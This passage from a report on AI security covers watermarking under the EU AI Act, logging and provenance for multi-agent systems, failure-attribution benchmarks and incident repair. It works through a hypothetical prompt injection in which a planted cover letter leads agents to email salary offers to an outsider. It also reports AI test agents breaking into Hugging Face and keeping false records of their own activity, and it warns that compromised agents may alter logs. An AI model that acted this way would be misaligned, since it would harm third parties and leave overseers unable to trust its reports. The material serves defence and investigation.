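National enforcement is uneven. *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Poland's AI office began work on 28 October and was the first national enforcement body for the Act to be fully set up. It adds that common technical standards for marking and detection are still in preparation. In Sweden, the telecoms regulator's mandate to check marking ends on 31 December, and the instructions for its successor don't mention supervision under the AI Act, according to Dagens PS's *2 december*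 (2026). For now, a provider's signature on the Code is better evidence of its intentions than of how well its marks work.

### Privacy and forgery

One objection to watermarks is that they could reveal who used a model. A whistleblower who asked a chatbot to polish a complaint, for example, would have reason to worry. InfoQ reports that Claude's watermark encodes no customer identity, prompts or conversation data. If this is accurate, the objection doesn't apply to Claude, but only because Anthropic chose to leave this information out. A watermark could technically include it.

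A provider could give each customer a different key. With a million customers, it would have to test a suspicious text against a million keys. At a threshold of 4, about 30 of them would match by chance, so the provider couldn't tell which customer was responsible. A stricter threshold would solve this, but it would require roughly 200 tokens of text instead of 75, which is still less than a page. Because the mathematics doesn't prevent this kind of tracing, people who rely on anonymity need a legal or contractual promise that providers won't add identifiers.

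Logs threaten privacy more directly, because they can link an account to everything its user requested. The Code makes them optional, and the guidelines don't require providers to keep a full history of where content came from. This protects users' privacy but makes it harder to find out who requested a harmful text.

Detectors create a conflict between privacy and security. Someone who checks a confidential document on a provider's website has to show it to the provider. The Commission would like detectors to run on the user's device, which would avoid this. But a green-list detector needs the secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can forge the mark or check whether an edited text has lost it. Keeping the detector on the provider's servers protects the key and lets the provider limit queries. Until a design can detect marks publicly without revealing how to make them, providers will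 have to give up some privacy or some security.

One objection to watermarks is that a forged one could do more harm than none, because people may trust it. The usual reply is that a watermark is only evidence of origin, not proof. That is enough for a newspaper deciding whether to investigate a suspicious article, but a job applicant needs to know that the company sent the exact words of an offer. The recruiting company should therefore sign its offers with its own key and include the agent's identifier and the name of the recruiter who approved the offer. If anyone then inserts a 20-token sentence, the signature check fails, whereas the watermark's score would hardly change.

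## Record what agents did, and investigate and repair after an incident

The signature on a job offer shows that the company sent it, but not what led an agent to write it. Suppose a candidate's salary offer is emailed to a stranger. The security team needs to know which agent sent it, on whose authority, and what input caused it to. The team also has to find everything else that input affected. Much of the evidence disappears when an agent finishes its task, so the company must decide what to record before an incident.

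### What a record needs to hold

A useful record of the outgoing email would contain at least these fields:

| Field | Example | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and model version | Notification agent, version 12, with its exact model and settings | What acted? |
| Delegation chain | Recruiter, orchestrator, notification agent | On whose authority? |
| Inputs with their origin | An instruction based on a report that drew on applicant 31's cover letter | What prompted the action? |
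| Tool call | Send email, with the exact recipient and text | What did the agent try to do? |
| Result | The mail server accepted the message at 10:04 | What actually happened? |
| Approval | None; the company's rules did not require one | Who or what allowed it? |

Access tokens can supply the delegation chain if they name both the user and the agent. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. It recommends storing as much of the agent's context as possible, even though inputs take up the most space, because manipulated text may exist only while the agent is running. A version number is enough for a data source that the agent can't change, but the company needs a full copy of anything the agent can write to. The record should also separate what the design allowed from what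 happened. For example, if a company requires approval for every email, the record should show whether anyone approved the email under investigation.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text can help show how a planted instruction affected the agent. However, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that it does not always reflect how the model reached its decision, so an investigator should check it against other records.

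Ezell and colleagues point out that public accounts of EchoLeak explain how data could leave Copilot, but not why the model followed the email's instructions. To find out, investigators would need the intermediate prompts, the model's outputs and reasoning, and a history of changes to Microsoft's defences.

### Tracing one leaked salary offer

A provenance graph links each event to the earlier events it drew on. The table gives such a graph for the leaked offer, leaving out the other applicants' letters:

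| Event | What happened | Who acted, and for whom | Drew on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Applicant 31 uploads a cover letter | Applicant 31 | – |
| 2 | A recruiter asks for a comparison of the applicants for post 14 | Recruiter | – |
| 3 | The orchestrator asks the database agent to read the applications | Orchestrator, for the recruiter | 2 |
| 4 | The database agent reads the cover letters | Database agent, for the recruiter | 1, 3 |
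| 5 | The database agent retrieves salary offers | Database agent, for the recruiter | 3, 4 |
| 6 | The database agent reports to the orchestrator | Database agent, for the recruiter | 4, 5 |
| 7 | The orchestrator tells the notification agent to send the offers | Orchestrator, for the recruiter | 2, 6 |
| 8 | The notification agent emails the offers to an outside address | Notification agent, for the recruiter | 7 |
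| 9 | The orchestrator gives the recruiter the comparison | Orchestrator, for the recruiter | 2, 6 |
| 10 | The database agent saves a note about applicant 31 | Database agent, for the recruiter | 4 |
| 11 | A week later, the database agent uses the note in a report | Database agent, for a second recruiter | 10 |

The investigator traces the leak backwards by starting at event 8 and following the last column. Event 8 leads to 7, then to 6, 5 and 4, and finally to two starting points, the recruiter's request and the cover letter. The letter is the likely cause because it mentions both salaries and an outside address, while the request mentions neither.

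To trace forwards, the investigator starts at event 1 and looks for every event that drew on it, directly or indirectly. This finds the leaked email, the comparison the recruiter read, the saved note and the second recruiter's report. Searching only the email logs would have missed the last three.

A link in this graph means only that the model had the earlier material in its context, so in a long session nearly every action would link to nearly every document. Reading each letter in a separate sub-agent, as suggested earlier to limit permissions, would also make the graph more informative.

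Developers can record agents' actions in an existing format. PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, describes how data, activities and responsible parties are related, and *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends it to prompts, model responses and tool use. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), following PROV's "actedOnBehalfOf" links reconstructs the full delegation chain.

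Software can also try to rebuild the graph later from an ordinary chronological log, as *AgentTrails* (2026) does. Recording the links as events happen is safer, because no benchmark with known answers exists for checking such reconstructions, and *AgentTrails* does not test its method on very long logs.

### Who should write the log

An agent's account of its own actions is model output, so a planted instruction can influence it. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may manipulate logs to conceal malicious activity. The systems that carry out the actions should therefore write the log. For example, the database should record each query, and the mail server should record each message it sends. The agents should not have permission to change either record.

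These systems also record details that the agent's software does not. In the postmark-mcp theft, a log of the model's tool calls would have looked normal, but the email service's record would have included the developer's hidden address.

Append-only storage accepts new entries but refuses to change or delete old ones. It protects the log from an agent or an intruder who has only ordinary access, but not from someone who controls the storage itself. A hash chain makes changes detectable by giving each entry a short fingerprint that also depends on the one before it:

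fingerprint of entry n = hash(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

Suppose a log has 1,000 entries and an intruder removes the planted sentence from entry 400. That entry no longer matches its fingerprint. But if the intruder can rewrite the log, they can recalculate every fingerprint from entry 400 onwards almost instantly, and the chain will look intact. To make such changes detectable, the company can regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside party. If it last did so after entry 900, the recalculated fingerprint for that entry won't match the outside copy, but the intruder can still rewrite the last 100 entries undetected.

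A valid chain does not prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded every event. Comparing independent records can expose some gaps. For example, if the mail server sent 212 messages and the agents' log contains 211, someone needs to find the missing one. Clocks on different machines may also show different times, so investigators should use the recorded links to establish the order of events where they can. Pustozerova and colleagues consider it an unsolved research problem to ensure that incident records are complete and reliable.

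### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives this timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack peaks |
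| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 29 July | Hugging Face publishes its technical findings |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a 37-page report, and two outside organisations publish a 91-page one |

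The outside organisations were METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI. They identified about 1,200 agents that had been in contact with one another, about 700 of which took part in the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* refers to "thousands" of agents, but the investigators' count is more specific.

OpenAI had useful evidence well before it understood what had happened, and it acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came six days after the attack's peak ended and three days after the victim's disclosure. A detailed log can help explain an attack afterwards, but it can't prevent one unless someone acts on it in time.

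Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident, with access that outsiders rarely get. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files. They relied heavily on AI agents to read this material, including one that had taken part in the attack. One of the researchers, Ajeya Cotra, told Axios that they didn't think that agent had deceived them but could not confirm this. The investigation covered only part of the incident, because OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July, and its staff had seen agents behaving unexpectedly as early as May.

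Some of the records the agents kept of their own activity proved false. Investigators should therefore check an agent's account against records from systems the agent could not control. They should also use a model that had no part in the incident to analyse the evidence, and have people check a sample of its findings against the original files.

OpenAI says it now monitors its agents' reasoning, tools and actions more closely, can stop unsafe tests faster, and isolates models more strongly during tests. The company's own account does not establish how well these changes work.

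### How well software can find the faulty step

Reading logs by hand is slow even when the system is small. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts label 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. This took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per run. The experts were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels and settled those through discussion.

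In the resulting benchmark, Who&When, a model reads the log of a failed run and has to name the responsible agent and the step with the decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues mainly tested GPT-4o. It identified the agent at fault most often when given the whole log at once (53.5 percent), and the faulty step most often when given the log one step at a time (14.2 percent). On the shorter logs, the whole-log method found the faulty step less often than random guessing would. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy at finding the faulty step was close to zero.

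Later results on the same benchmark are much better:

| System | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, best score on each measure (2025) | All | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, simple prompting (2026) | Shorter | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, simple prompting (2026) | Longer | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| GLM-5.2 with DeFA (2026) | All | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The Opus 5 results come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Their percentages suggest they tested on only about 63 shorter logs and 28 longer ones, so the comparison with the 2025 results is rough.

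A better method can help as much as a better model. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model build a graph of which steps used which earlier results. The model then marks suspicious steps, traces their effects and chooses the decisive error. In one run, an agent retrieved a film ranking, a second agent overlooked a film in it, and a later step gave the wrong total. The graph connected the three steps, which let the model find the second agent's mistake. With GLM-5.2, DeFA found the step with the decisive error in 52.7 percent of runs, compared with 17.9 percent when the same model read the whole log and 43.5 percent for the best rival method.

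DeFA's advantage largely disappears if an answer within three steps of the error counts as correct. It then scores 69 to 72 percent, depending on the model, and the best alternative scores 69 to 73 percent. An investigator who plans to read the surrounding steps may do just as well with a simpler method.

The strongest evidence here for logging agents' inputs comes from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026). In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, they collected 220 failures with complete records of what each agent read and wrote, along with the systems' design and settings. When they removed the inputs and the system information, the share of failures traced to the correct step fell from 30 to 17 percent, and the share traced to the correct agent fell from 66 to 54 percent. They also judge that at least 21 percent of the original Who&When failures can't be reliably explained from the agents' outputs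 alone.

High scores on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, should be treated with more caution. According to *ReCast* (2026), its 12,326 failures were made by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the cases where the run then failed. DeFA found the right step in 80.3 percent of 300 text runs from the benchmark, but inserted errors can be easy to recognise. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that judged each step without seeing the rest of the run. It found the inserted error in 95 to 100 percent of runs from two of the benchmark's systems.

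In one of those systems, the agent's written reasoning nearly always stopped after the error. Models trained on its labels scored almost 100 percent, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error. Models not trained on the labels lost at most nine points. DeFA does not train on the labels, so its lead over rival methods may well be real, but its score of 80.3 percent probably overstates how well it would do on natural failures.

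All of these tests cover ordinary mistakes, not attacks. The log of an attack contains the planted text, which might mislead the model that reads it. Current tools are therefore useful for deciding where to look first, but too unreliable for deciding who was at fault.

### Why finding the cause takes a comparison run

The provenance graph shows that the cover letter could have caused the salary offers to travel from the database to the stranger, but not that they would have stayed in the company without it. The database agent might include salary offers in every comparison, or another letter might contain the same request. As with the test logs discussed earlier, investigators need a replay to find out.

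To test the letter, the team can build an isolated copy of the system with a fake mail server and run the recruiter's request with and without the planted sentence, keeping everything else the same. Models vary from run to run, so one run of each version is not enough. If the email goes out in 14 of 20 runs with the sentence and none of 20 without it, the sentence almost certainly caused the email. If the email still goes out in 13 of 20 runs without the sentence, removing the letter will not fix the problem.

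A few failed replays prove little, just as a short security test can miss an attack that works only occasionally. The comparison also needs the original model version, settings and data, because if the company has updated the model since the leak, the team is testing a different system.

Replays have so far improved automatic attribution only a little. When Chen and colleagues let an agent rerun the failed systems to test its hypotheses, it identified the correct step in 33 percent of failures, up from 30 percent, or about six more out of 220. However, their test measures agreement with human labels, which depend on how responsibility is defined. Who&When assigns responsibility to the earliest decisive error, while Chen and colleagues assign it to a later checking agent if that agent was supposed to catch the error and didn't. In the salary leak, the database agent would be responsible under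 the first definition and a reviewer that approved the email could be responsible under the second, and the company should probably fix both.

### Repairing the system

The team should not wait for a proven cause before it acts. For the salary leak, the response could go in this order:

1. Stop the harm. Block the notification agent's outgoing email and all writes to shared memory. Save a copy of each agent's context before shutting it down, because a restart may erase it.
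2. Revoke the credentials that the affected agents held or could read, along with every token derived from them. Do this all at once, since a gradual replacement gave the attacker a second chance in the Trivy breach.
3. Quarantine the affected agents, the cover letter and any memory or document that repeats its request.
4. Find the derived memories and outputs by tracing forwards from the letter. Search other applications for similar requests too, because the attacker may have submitted more than one.
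5. Restore what the attack changed. Delete the note about applicant 31, redo the comparison and the second recruiter's report, and review any decisions based on them.
6. Verify the repair. Repeat the attack in the isolated copy, confirm that the old credentials no longer work, and check that no active memory leads back to the letter. Then reconnect the agents.

The graph makes the fifth step less destructive because staff can use it to correct only the affected records. Restoring the whole database from a backup made before the letter arrived would remove the false note, but it would also erase every genuine application received since then.

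Some damage is permanent. The company can't recall the email, so it has to tell the candidates whose salary offers leaked.

### Five questions to ask about any defence

Yang and colleagues describe every defence by the attack path it targets, what it can observe, when it intervenes, what it has to trust and what recovery remains if it fails. The table applies these questions to a check on email recipients and to an alert based on the log:

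| Question | Recipient check | Log alert |
|---|---|---|
| Which path does it target? | Private data leaving by email | Any path that the log covers |
| What does it observe? | The recipient of each message | Recorded actions and the links between them |
| When does it intervene? | Before the message leaves | After the system has recorded something suspicious |
| What does it trust? | The list of permitted recipients, and that all email passes through the check | The systems that write the log, and that their records are complete |
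| What recovery remains? | Staff still have to remove the planted request from reports and memory | Staff may have to deal with a completed leak, but can trace what it affected |

The recipient check would have kept the salary offers inside the company, but the false note would still have reached the second recruiter. If the team treated the blocked email as the end of the incident, it would never look for the note. The log alert could lead staff to the note but might come too late to stop the email, so the company needs both the check and the alert.

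The questions also help a buyer check a vendor's claims. A product that "detects compromised agents" may monitor only messages between agents, not shared memory. One that "contains" them may leave their credentials active.

### How much to record

Full logs can grow quickly because a model processes its whole context again at every step. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens. Saving the whole context every time would store 2.55 million tokens, while saving each new piece once and referring back to it would store 100,000. The second method loses nothing as long as the log also records which pieces were in the context at each step.

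Searching a large provenance graph can still be slow. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests keeping full provenance for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. But nobody knows in advance which low-risk actions will matter. The salary leak, for example, began with the routine step of reading a cover letter. A safer version would keep full provenance for every action for a short time, then reduce the detail only for events that did not lead to a high-risk action or a lasting memory.

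Privacy is the stronger objection to full logging, because a log of every cover letter, salary offer and conversation would be a valuable target for attackers and a second copy of data that the company may have a duty to delete. The company can store the sensitive text separately under encryption and keep only a fingerprint of it in the log. Staff can then delete the text without breaking the hash chain. The fingerprint should include a secret random value, because otherwise someone could recover a salary by trying every plausible figure.

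Investigators may need more information than an incident report should disclose. Ezell and colleagues propose including redacted logs in reports and giving fuller logs to investigators who request them. Pustozerova and colleagues note that an attacker might cause an incident to force a company to reveal confidential information in its report, and redaction also reduces this risk.

How long to keep the logs is harder to settle. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that the company extends if an investigation begins, with longer periods for agents that handle money or other sensitive tasks. They note that Anthropic's default in 2025 was 30 days, and that some Anthropic and OpenAI business customers had agreements under which the provider normally stored nothing. A company with such an agreement has to keep its own records.

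The EU's AI Act requires operators of high-risk systems, which include many recruiting tools, to keep logs for at least six months. For these systems, the duty starts in December 2027. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the Act does not explicitly require logs to cover tool calls, memory writes or delegation, and six months may be too short to discover an attack that builds up slowly. A fixed period is especially unsuitable for memories. If the database agent can use a note for two years, the company should keep the record of the note's source for at least that long.
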